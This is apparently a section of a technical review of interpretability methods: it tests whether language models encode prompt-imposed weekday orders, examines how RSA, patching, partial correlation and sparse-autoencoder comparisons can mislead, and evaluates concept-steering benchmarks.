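Many language models arrange the weekdays in a ring, from Monday round to Sunday. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) tested whether whole embeddings followed this ring or a different one declared in the prompt. The prompts declared a calendar in which the only valid order was, for example, Wednesday, Monday and so on, with the last day leading back to the first.

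1. Ask questions such as "What is 2 steps after Monday?", using six phrasings and one to six steps, and record the embedding of the last token before the answer, three quarters of the way through the network.
2. Average the 36 embeddings for each day, subtract the mean over all days, and compute the cosine distances between the averages.
3. Write a hypothesis matrix in which the distance between two days is the number of steps between them, going the shorter way round the imposed ring.
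4. Compute Spearman's correlation over the 21 pairs, and repeat with a rival matrix for the ordinary week.

They did this for ten random orders and also tested months, clock hours, zodiac signs and musical notes. They assessed significance with 2,000 permutations of the labels. In the two largest models, Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, every order of every concept was significant, with p-values of at most 0.008 for the seven-item concepts and below 0.001 for the twelve-item ones. The p-value for seven days cannot fall below about 0.003, because a ring can start at any day and run in either direction, so 14 of the 5,040 possible orders share the same matrix.

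Comparison with a rival matrix is more informative than the p-value because it shows that the same words produced a different geometry under each prompt. When the prompt imposed a new order, Gemma 31B's distances correlated at 0.84 with that order and −0.04 with the ordinary week. When the prompt gave the ordinary week, they correlated at 0.87 with that week and −0.10 with the new order.

Averaging over step counts could by itself create a ring for the twelve-item concepts. If the last token's embedding contained only the coming answer, and the vectors for the twelve months were unrelated, each month's average would combine the six months that follow it in the imposed order. Neighbouring months would share five of those six answers, months two steps apart would share four, and so on. The RSA correlation with the imposed ring would then be 1, even though no month's vector contained any information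 about order. With seven days, six steps cover all the other days, so every pair shares five answers and no ring appears. The weekday results are therefore stronger evidence, as are the results from prompts that merely mentioned a day or put it in a short story. In those two kinds of prompt, Gemma 31B's correlation with the imposed order was still higher than its correlation with the ordinary week, by 0.52 and 0.46 respectively.

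### Does the model use the ring?

To test whether the models used the imposed order, David and Fomin patched the embedding of the day named in the question, replacing it with that of a second day, and checked whether the answer became the day after the second one. They did this with both an imposed order and the ordinary one, where guessing would succeed 14 per cent of the time. The table gives the success rate at each test's best layer. The last column shows whether patching the day's token also worked at a deep layer while patching a neighbouring token did not.

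| Model | RSA, imposed order | RSA, ordinary order | Patching, imposed | Patching, ordinary | Clean effect at a deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B | 0.87 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Gemma 12B | 0.81 | −0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Gemma E4B | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0.48 | No |
| Gemma E2B | 0.60 | −0.06 | 0.90 | 0.00 | No |
| Qwen 27B | 0.67 | −0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Qwen 9B | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.00 | No |
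| Qwen 4B | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 1.00 | No |

RSA and patching agree for the largest models but not for every model. Gemma E4B had a higher RSA correlation with the imposed order than Qwen 27B, yet only Qwen 27B passed the patching test. In Qwen 9B, the distances between days matched the ordinary week more closely than the imposed order, but 89 per cent of the patched answers followed the imposed order. The patching succeeded at early layers, where replacing a day's embedding is much like changing the word in the prompt. These results suggest that the model could mostly answer by the imposed order without arranging the days in that order at the layer used for RSA.

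Even the clean results don't show that the models used the ring. David and Fomin found the ring at the last token, but they patched the day's own token, where the embeddings still followed the ordinary week. The patch changes which day the question is about, so a model that looked up the new day in the prompt's list and read off the next entry would pass the patching test with or without a ring. David and Fomin acknowledge that their patching does not identify which geometric direction carries the effect.

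### What eight models can show

David and Fomin checked RSA against four other measures. Two of these are rank correlations across eight models. Seven of the models are in the table, and the eighth is Llama 3.1 8B, which had an RSA correlation of only 0.08.

- **Shape in principal components:** RSA correlated at 0.93 with how cleanly the days formed a ring in a plot of the leading principal components, judged by how seldom the ring crossed itself.
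- **Behaviour:** RSA correlated at 0.83 with the accuracy of one-step answers under the imposed order.
- **Topology:** Persistent homology grows a ball around each point and records how long a loop of overlapping balls lasts before it fills in. With a ring imposed on unrelated nouns, the longest-lived loop in Gemma 31B lasted 11.5 times as long as in random points. With an imposed tree, it lasted only 2.0 times as long.
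- **A fitted circular probe:** The paper lists this as a fourth measure but gives no figure for it.

The correlation of 0.93 is less surprising than the 0.83, because both of its measures summarise the same averaged embeddings. Behaviour is a more independent check, but there are only eight models. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.83 would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.97 if the models were independent, but four are Gemma models and three are Qwen models. Pinier and colleagues likewise caution that their 17 related models are not independent samples.

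A split into two groups could also account for much of the 0.83, as it did with the animate and inanimate items in the brain recordings. Gemma 12B, Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B answered every one-step question correctly. Separating these three models from the other five is enough to give a rank correlation of 0.73 with the weekday RSA scores. The data support the claim that models with a clear ring tend to be the ones that can do the task, but they give little support for any finer ranking.

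David and Fomin note that the two correlations are not independent of model size, and treat them as a sign that the measures agree, not as estimates of an effect. Size probably doesn't fully explain the correlations, because the weekday RSA scores have a rank correlation of only about 0.5 with the models' nominal parameter counts. General ability could still improve the ring and the answers separately.

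### Why RSA followed behaviour in one study only

David and Fomin compared whole models, and a more capable model may well have both a clearer ring and better answers. Opiełka and colleagues instead compared heads within a model, where general ability is constant and many heads can contain information that only a few pass on to the output.

Their hypothesis matrices also differed in how closely they matched what the task requires. To answer questions about an imposed order, a model must use that order in some form. But it can find antonyms using one mechanism for open-ended prompts and another for multiple-choice prompts, so the task does not require the shared representation that the relation matrix describes.

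RSA scores can also stay about the same within one model while its behaviour changes. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, gave four open models long sequences of unrelated words that traced a random walk over a hidden grid or line. The distances between the words' embeddings came to match the distances between their positions in that layout. The models reliably predicted a valid next word when the walk was part of their own reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The correlation with the hidden layout was about the same in both conditions, and if anything slightly higher where the models struggled. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the response.

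In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) found that RSA and causal tests agreed. They trained small transformers to continue ABA or ABB patterns made from arbitrary tokens. They first used patching to identify three heads that affected which rule the model applied. RSA then showed that these heads' outputs were similar for prompts with the same rule, whatever the tokens. These models had learned only this task, which may be why the same heads both represented the rule and determined the answer.

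### Rival matrices and partial correlation

A good match with one hypothesis matrix means little if a rival matrix would match equally well. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) therefore compares the same embeddings with two matrices, one for shared meaning and one for shared output labels. Pinier and colleagues scored each attention head against the same-pattern matrix and also against same-alphabet and same-format matrices.

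Two hypothesis matrices are easiest to tell apart when the researcher independently varies the properties they encode. Opiełka and colleagues presented every relation in every format, so about 55 per cent of same-relation pairs share a question type, almost the same share as among all pairs. The matrices for relation and question type are therefore nearly uncorrelated, and an attention head cannot score well on one just by matching the other.

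If the matrices do correlate, partial correlation can remove the rival's influence. Let *r* be the correlation between the model's matrix and the hypothesis, *s* the correlation between the model's matrix and the rival, and *t* the correlation between the hypothesis and the rival. The partial correlation is

(*r* − *st*) / √((1 − *s*²)(1 − *t*²))

Suppose a head's matrix correlates at 0.40 with a relation matrix and at 0.60 with a format matrix, and the relation and format matrices correlate with each other at 0.50 because most antonym prompts are multiple choice. The partial correlation with the relation matrix, controlling for format, is (0.40 − 0.30)/0.69 = 0.14, so most of the apparent match came from format.

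*Analyzing analytical methods* (2020) uses a closely related measure, the coefficient of partial determination, for models of spoken language. It is the proportional fall in the error of a regression on the rival matrix when the model's matrix is added as a second predictor. With one added predictor, it equals the squared partial correlation, which is 0.02 in the example.

Partial correlation corrects only for rivals the researcher has thought of and measured. One possible rival is concreteness, how tangible a word's meaning is. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) identifies concreteness as the property behind the match between language models and human similarity judgments. Partial correlation also fails when the two hypotheses predict the same matrix, as with the ripe red apples and unripe green ones, because *t* is then 1 and the formula divides zero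 by zero.

Showing that a model uses a representation requires intervening on the representation itself, which neither rival matrices nor partial correlation does. To do this, Li and Webb averaged the embeddings for each rule at the token that completes the example pattern, then subtracted one rule's average from the embedding and added the other's. In models trained on varied data, this switched nearly all answers to those of the other rule. Models trained with every token in a fixed role were still almost always right on similar prompts, but the swap changed hardly any of their answers. They had apparently learned which tokens go where instead of the rule.

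An equivalent test for the weekdays would move the last token's embedding to another position on the ring, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer changes accordingly. David and Fomin leave this to future work, partly because moving along a ring takes more than adding a fixed vector.

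## Sparse autoencoders and other dictionaries of many directions

The methods described so far return one direction, or a handful, for a concept the researcher named in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions at once, without labels. Its encoder turns an item's embedding into a code, a list of non-negative numbers that are mostly zero. Its decoder multiplies each direction by the matching number in the code and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding. A latent is a direction together with its entry in the code.

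### Codes, reconstructions and projections

The encoder computes inner products, much as a projection does, but then sets most of them to zero, so the resulting code is not a list of projections. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the *k* largest, so a latent's entry in the code depends on which other latents are active.

A researcher can build the distance matrix from the codes, from the rebuilt embeddings, or from a few chosen latents. The choice matters when directions overlap. Suppose a dictionary has a cat direction (1, 0) and a dog direction (0.8, 0.6), with a cosine of 0.8 between them, and the encoder keeps only the larger projection. A photograph of a cat with the embedding (1, 0) has projections of 1 and 0.8, so its code is (1, 0). A photograph of a dog at (0.8, 0.6) has the code (0, 1). The two codes are 1.41 apart, but the rebuilt embeddings are only 0.63 apart. The order of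 the distances can change too. A close-up of the cat at (2, 0) has the code (2, 0), and it is 1 away from the first cat photograph in both the codes and the rebuilt embeddings. The first cat photograph is therefore closer to the close-up when distances are measured between codes, but closer to the dog when they are measured between rebuilt embeddings.

| Pair | Codes | Reconstructions | Projections |
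|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Cat and close-up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Dog and close-up | 2.24 | 1.34 | 1.34 |

The cat's code is closer to the code of its own close-up than to the dog's, but its reconstruction is closer to the dog's than to the close-up's. The projections bring the cat and dog even closer together, because they count the overlap between the directions a second time.

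Reconstructions are a poor basis for comparing dictionaries. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the embeddings, so its reconstructions should give nearly the same similarity matrix as the original embeddings, whichever directions it uses. The matrices from two SAEs can therefore correlate highly even if the SAEs use different directions.

Codes do depend on how a dictionary divides up the embedding, sometimes too much. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together, even if the reconstruction is exact. For example, one dictionary may have a single latent for birds, while another has two latents with that same direction, one for songbirds and one for other birds. A robin and a gull with equal activations are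 at distance 0 in the first dictionary's codes and 1.41 in the second's, although their reconstructions are identical.

Sparse codes also produce many tied distances, because any two items that share no active latent have a cosine distance of exactly 1. If each item activated 16 of 10,000 latents at random, about 97 per cent of pairs would be tied. Real codes overlap more, but Kendall's tau-a is still a safer choice than Spearman's correlation here. Euclidean distance breaks the ties, but only according to how strongly each item activates its own latents.

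### The same features in different arrangements

Overlapping directions also affect comparisons between networks. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect on RSA. If two items contain the features in amounts *z*ᵢ and *z*ⱼ, the inner product of their embeddings is *z*ᵢᵀ*Gz*ⱼ, where *G* is the matrix of inner products between the feature directions. For a large sample of uncorrelated features with equal variance, the RSA correlation between two networks with the same features is the cosine between their *G* matrices and does not depend on the feature amounts.

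If each network independently packs *n* features into *m* dimensions along normally distributed random directions, this cosine averages about *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). Two networks that pack the same 1,000 features into 100 dimensions would then have an RSA correlation of only 0.09, while two networks with 500 dimensions that share only half of their 1,000 features would reach 0.17. Liu and colleagues also found, in simulations using linear CKA, that networks sharing fewer features can score higher. Independent random packing is a worst case, since networks with similar training may arrange their features similarly.

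If features are sparse enough, a suitable decoder can recover them from the compressed embeddings, so comparing the recovered codes instead of the embeddings should raise the agreement. Liu and colleagues found this in simulations and in most of the layers they compared between pairs of image networks. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) reports similar gains, both between networks and between networks and brains. Both papers measured these gains with linear regression, not RSA. For the image networks, Liu and colleagues also trained the two SAEs jointly to share one code and gave each SAE twice as many latents as the network had dimensions. These choices gave the codes advantages over the raw embeddings that are unrelated to superposition.

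### Comparing dictionaries without matching them

Comparing two dictionaries latent by latent requires first deciding which latents correspond. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) pairs each latent in one SAE with its own partner in another SAE initialized with a different random seed. The cosine similarities between partners fall into two clusters. Some latents have a close counterpart, while others, which the paper calls orphans, have a nearly unrelated partner. Smaller SAEs share a larger fraction of their latents.

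One-to-one pairing is impossible when the dictionaries differ in size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2, a small language model. Many latents in the larger SAE resemble one in the smaller, but 657 have no close counterpart. The smaller SAE reconstructs embeddings less accurately on inputs where these 657 are active, so these latents contain information that the smaller SAE lacks.

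RSA avoids this problem, because the size of a distance matrix depends only on the number of items, and reordering the latents doesn't change the distances. RSA can also compare an SAE with human similarity judgments, which have no latents to match. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies representational similarity measures with latents instead of inputs as the items, which requires first pairing the latents by how strongly their activations correlate.

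RSA compares two dictionaries without matching their directions, so a low correlation does not show where they differ. The distance matrices can help locate the differences. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) normalises two models' distance matrices, subtracts one from the other, and clusters the result to find groups of inputs that only one model places close together. This method also needs no matching, and it works for embeddings of different dimension.

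To find the latents responsible, Suvorikova and colleagues used optimal transport, a method for moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Each latent's weight is its share of the dictionary's total energy (its mean squared activation). The penalty for moving weight between two latents is larger when their activations overlap less across the texts. The solution can split one latent's weight among several counterparts. For example, two SAEs for a very small language model each had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". 99 per cent of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this filled only 55 per cent of the second one's weight, so the second latent covered more than the first.

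They then compared SAEs from different seeds in three other language models, at two dictionary sizes per model. The weakest latents, with about 10 per cent of the energy, accounted for 28 to 40 per cent of the transport cost. The strongest, with half of the energy, accounted for only 16 to 29 per cent. Since strong latents dominate Euclidean distances, two dictionaries could have a high RSA correlation and still differ in most of their weak latents.

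### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) tests whether SAEs find the concepts that people would name by comparing them with concept bottleneck models (CBMs). A CBM is an image classifier that first scores each picture on human-defined concepts and then predicts its class from those scores. It has a direction for each concept, so it is a supervised dictionary.

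Rocchi and colleagues describe each dictionary by its cone, the set of all sums of its directions with non-negative weights. The cone of the cat and dog directions above is a narrow wedge. The reversed cat direction, (−1, 0), lies in the same plane but outside the wedge. A projected matrix cannot show this difference because it ignores signs.

An SAE should find far more than the CBM's concepts, so the two cones need not match. The researchers asked instead whether the SAE's cone contains the CBM's directions, and used several measures:

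- **Coverage** approximates each CBM direction by a non-negative combination of SAE directions, with a penalty that favours using few of them. It is the total squared length of the approximations divided by that of the CBM directions.
- **Geometric alignment** takes each SAE direction's highest absolute correlation with any CBM direction and averages over the SAE directions.
- **Activation alignment** does the same with the latents' activations over the images.
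- ***R*²** is the share of variance in the CBM's concept scores that a linear regression on the SAE's codes can predict.
- **Top-*k* F1** maps each SAE latent to the CBM concept it correlates with best, then checks whether the 20 most active latents and concepts agree on each image.

RSA is poorly suited to testing whether one method's concepts are contained in another's. Suppose a CBM's scores consist of ten independent features of equal variance, and an SAE's code contains those ten plus 990 more independent features of the same variance. By the variance formula for squared distances, the two dissimilarity matrices correlate at only √(10/1000) = 0.1, even though the SAE contains every CBM concept.

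But coverage has a serious problem of its own, which a control with untrained, random SAEs revealed. The table shows results for a vision transformer (ViT) on ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, and CUB, a set of bird photographs. The last column is the average of geometric and activation alignment.

| SAE | Coverage | *R*² | Top-*k* F1 | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
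| ImageNet, random | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| CUB, trained | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.092 |
| CUB, random | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.092 |

The random SAEs had much higher coverage because random directions spread out over the whole space, while training concentrates directions where the embeddings lie. These SAEs had twice as many directions as dimensions, and non-negative combinations of that many random directions have an even chance of reaching every point in the space. High coverage is therefore weak evidence about the concepts. On CUB, the random SAE also nearly matched the trained one on *R*² and tied with it on alignment.

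Rocchi and colleagues conclude that no measure is sufficient alone, but they call two of the six SAE types they compared superior partly because of their coverage. On CUB, those two types had high *R*² and alignment but lower top-*k* F1 than most of the others. Letting more latents be active at once raised coverage, *R*² and F1 but lowered geometric alignment, so the best sparsity also depends on the measure.

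### Concepts that only one network has

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, argue that RSA and similar measures give a single number without showing what makes two networks alike or different. They use their method, RSVC, to look for concepts in one network that the other lacks.

1. Take the images that either network assigns to a class, such as "barbell", and cut them into patches.
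2. In each network, factorise the patches' activations into ten concept directions and a non-negative coefficient for each concept in each patch.
3. Train a regression to predict one network's coefficients from the other network's activations, with a penalty that favours using few neurons.
4. Correlate the predicted and actual coefficients for each concept.

RSVC does not require matching individual concepts between networks, because the regression uses all of the second network's activations. Its result can also differ by direction, unlike an RSA correlation, which is the same both ways. For example, network A's activations may predict all of network B's concepts even if one of A's concepts cannot be predicted from B's activations.

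To test the method, the researchers trained two bird classifiers on photographs, some of which had an added pink square. In the first network's training data, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the common eider pictures and on no other species. In the second network's data, it appeared on half of the pictures of every species, so it was useless for classification. Both networks reached about 34 per cent accuracy. The second network could not predict the first network's pink-square concept (the correlation was near zero), but it predicted two other concepts well.

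In ordinary ImageNet networks, most concepts had a similarity above 0.6. To check whether the differences affected the output, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one concept's coefficients with values predicted from the other network, rebuilt the activations, and passed them to the classifier. Poorer predictions changed the output more when the concept was important to the class, but even bad predictions had no effect when it was unimportant. Most of the differences in behaviour came from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, but a few important concepts were nearly unique to one network.

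One of these was a concept in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, that responded to hands lifting a barbell. Predictions from a small vision transformer were too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. The researchers suggest that the transformer has no feature for hands lifting weights. But they tested only one layer, with a sparse linear regression, so the transformer might encode the hands elsewhere or in a less direct form.

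### Translation and concept consistency

Researchers can also train two networks' dictionaries to agree from the start, but "agree" can mean several things. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two properties. Translation means that encoding an item with network A's encoder and decoding it with B's decoder gives B's embedding of the item. Concept consistency means that both encoders give the item the same code. Each property can hold for every item or only for the distribution as a whole. If translation holds only for the distribution, the translated embeddings have the same distribution as B's embeddings, but individual items may get the wrong embeddings.

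RSA compares sparse autoencoders on individual items, but it can't establish that two autoencoders, A and B, give each item the same code or that B's decoder works on A's codes. If B's latents are A's in a different order, the similarity matrices computed from their codes correlate at 1, yet the codes differ and B's decoder would turn A's codes into the wrong embeddings.

In theory, translation and concept consistency imply each other if reconstruction is perfect and no two codes decode to the same embedding. SAEs can violate the second condition, as the songbird latents did, so Dhimoila and colleagues scored the two properties separately. They trained SAEs on three vision networks with different objectives and scored them using reconstruction and tests such as whether removing a concept works across networks. All the objectives in the table include reconstruction.

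| Added objective | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Concept consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Translation, for distributions only | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Both, for distributions only | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Both, for distributions, plus 1 per cent paired items | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Training for concept consistency did not improve translation, and training for translation produced only a little concept consistency. Without pairs, matching distributions produced no concept consistency. Matching only the distribution of translated embeddings raised the translation score to 0.52, but the translations explained none of the variance in the actual embeddings. Pairing 1% of the items worked about as well as fully paired training, or better. Cycle consistency, which checks whether an item translated to the other network and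 back returns to its starting point, did not replace pairing, since an item can return correctly even when the first translation is wrong. A dictionary trained on it scored 0.07 for translation and zero for concept consistency.

The scoring also showed a weakness in crosscoders, which sum the codes from several networks' encoders into one shared code. Concept consistency was 0.79 with the shared code but zero when each encoder worked alone. In a human study, participants chose which of two sets of images matched a latent from another network. They did better when the combined score was high (an odds ratio of 1.5 compared with low-scoring latents from trained alignments), so the score reflects a similarity that people can see.

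### Does one direction suffice for a concept with many values?

Many concepts, such as countries or days of the week, take more than two values, and one direction often cannot reproduce their geometry. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, the squared distances between them along a single direction in the circle's plane have a correlation of only 0.55 with their squared distances in the full plane. If ten countries are all equally far apart, preserving those distances takes nine dimensions, because no three of them can be equally far apart on a line, no four in a plane, and so on.

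In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction is enough for steering. They compared ten methods on six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) in four language models. They sampled points from each method's representation, mixed them into the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts, and had another model judge the answers. The score, from 0 to 2, combines whether the concept appeared, how varied its values were, and whether the text was fluent and followed the prompt.

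The single direction was the difference in mean activation between texts with and without the concept. The affine subspace was a set of directions plus an offset equal to the concept's average activation. The subspace in the table is the one spanned by the differences between the means for the concept's values. For the SAE, the researchers chose the latents whose activity best indicated the concept and sampled from the span of their directions.

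| Method | All concepts, Gemma 1B | Days, Gemma 1B | Days, Gemma 27B | Days, Llama 8B | Days, Qwen 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single direction | 1.04 | 1.12 | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| SAE latents | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Affine subspace | 1.59 | 1.81 | 1.76 | 1.81 | 1.71 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 0.86 | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

Affine subspaces clearly outperformed single directions and SAE latents, and Appapogu and colleagues conclude that one direction does not capture such concepts well. But much of the advantage came from the offset. A baseline that sampled equally in all directions around the concept's average, without using any concept directions, scored 1.39 in Gemma 1B, higher than the single direction. This baseline did much worse in the other models, so the directions matter there. In Gemma 1B, the scores of affine subspaces changed little between 1 and 16 dimensions,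 which suggests that one direction with a good offset would do nearly as well as several.

The sampling rule may also have put single directions and SAE latents at a disadvantage. It draws each coefficient from a normal distribution centred on zero, so half the samples along a single direction point away from the concept if there is no offset. For SAE latents, the rule produces negative coefficients, which the SAE never uses. Sampling only non-negative coefficients for SAE latents, or adding the same offset to every method, would make the comparison fairer.

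RSA on Euclidean distances could not have detected the effect of the offset, because adding the same offset to every point leaves the distances between them unchanged. Two representations of the weekdays could have an RSA correlation of 1 and still steer the model very differently if only one is centred where the model's activations for weekdays lie.
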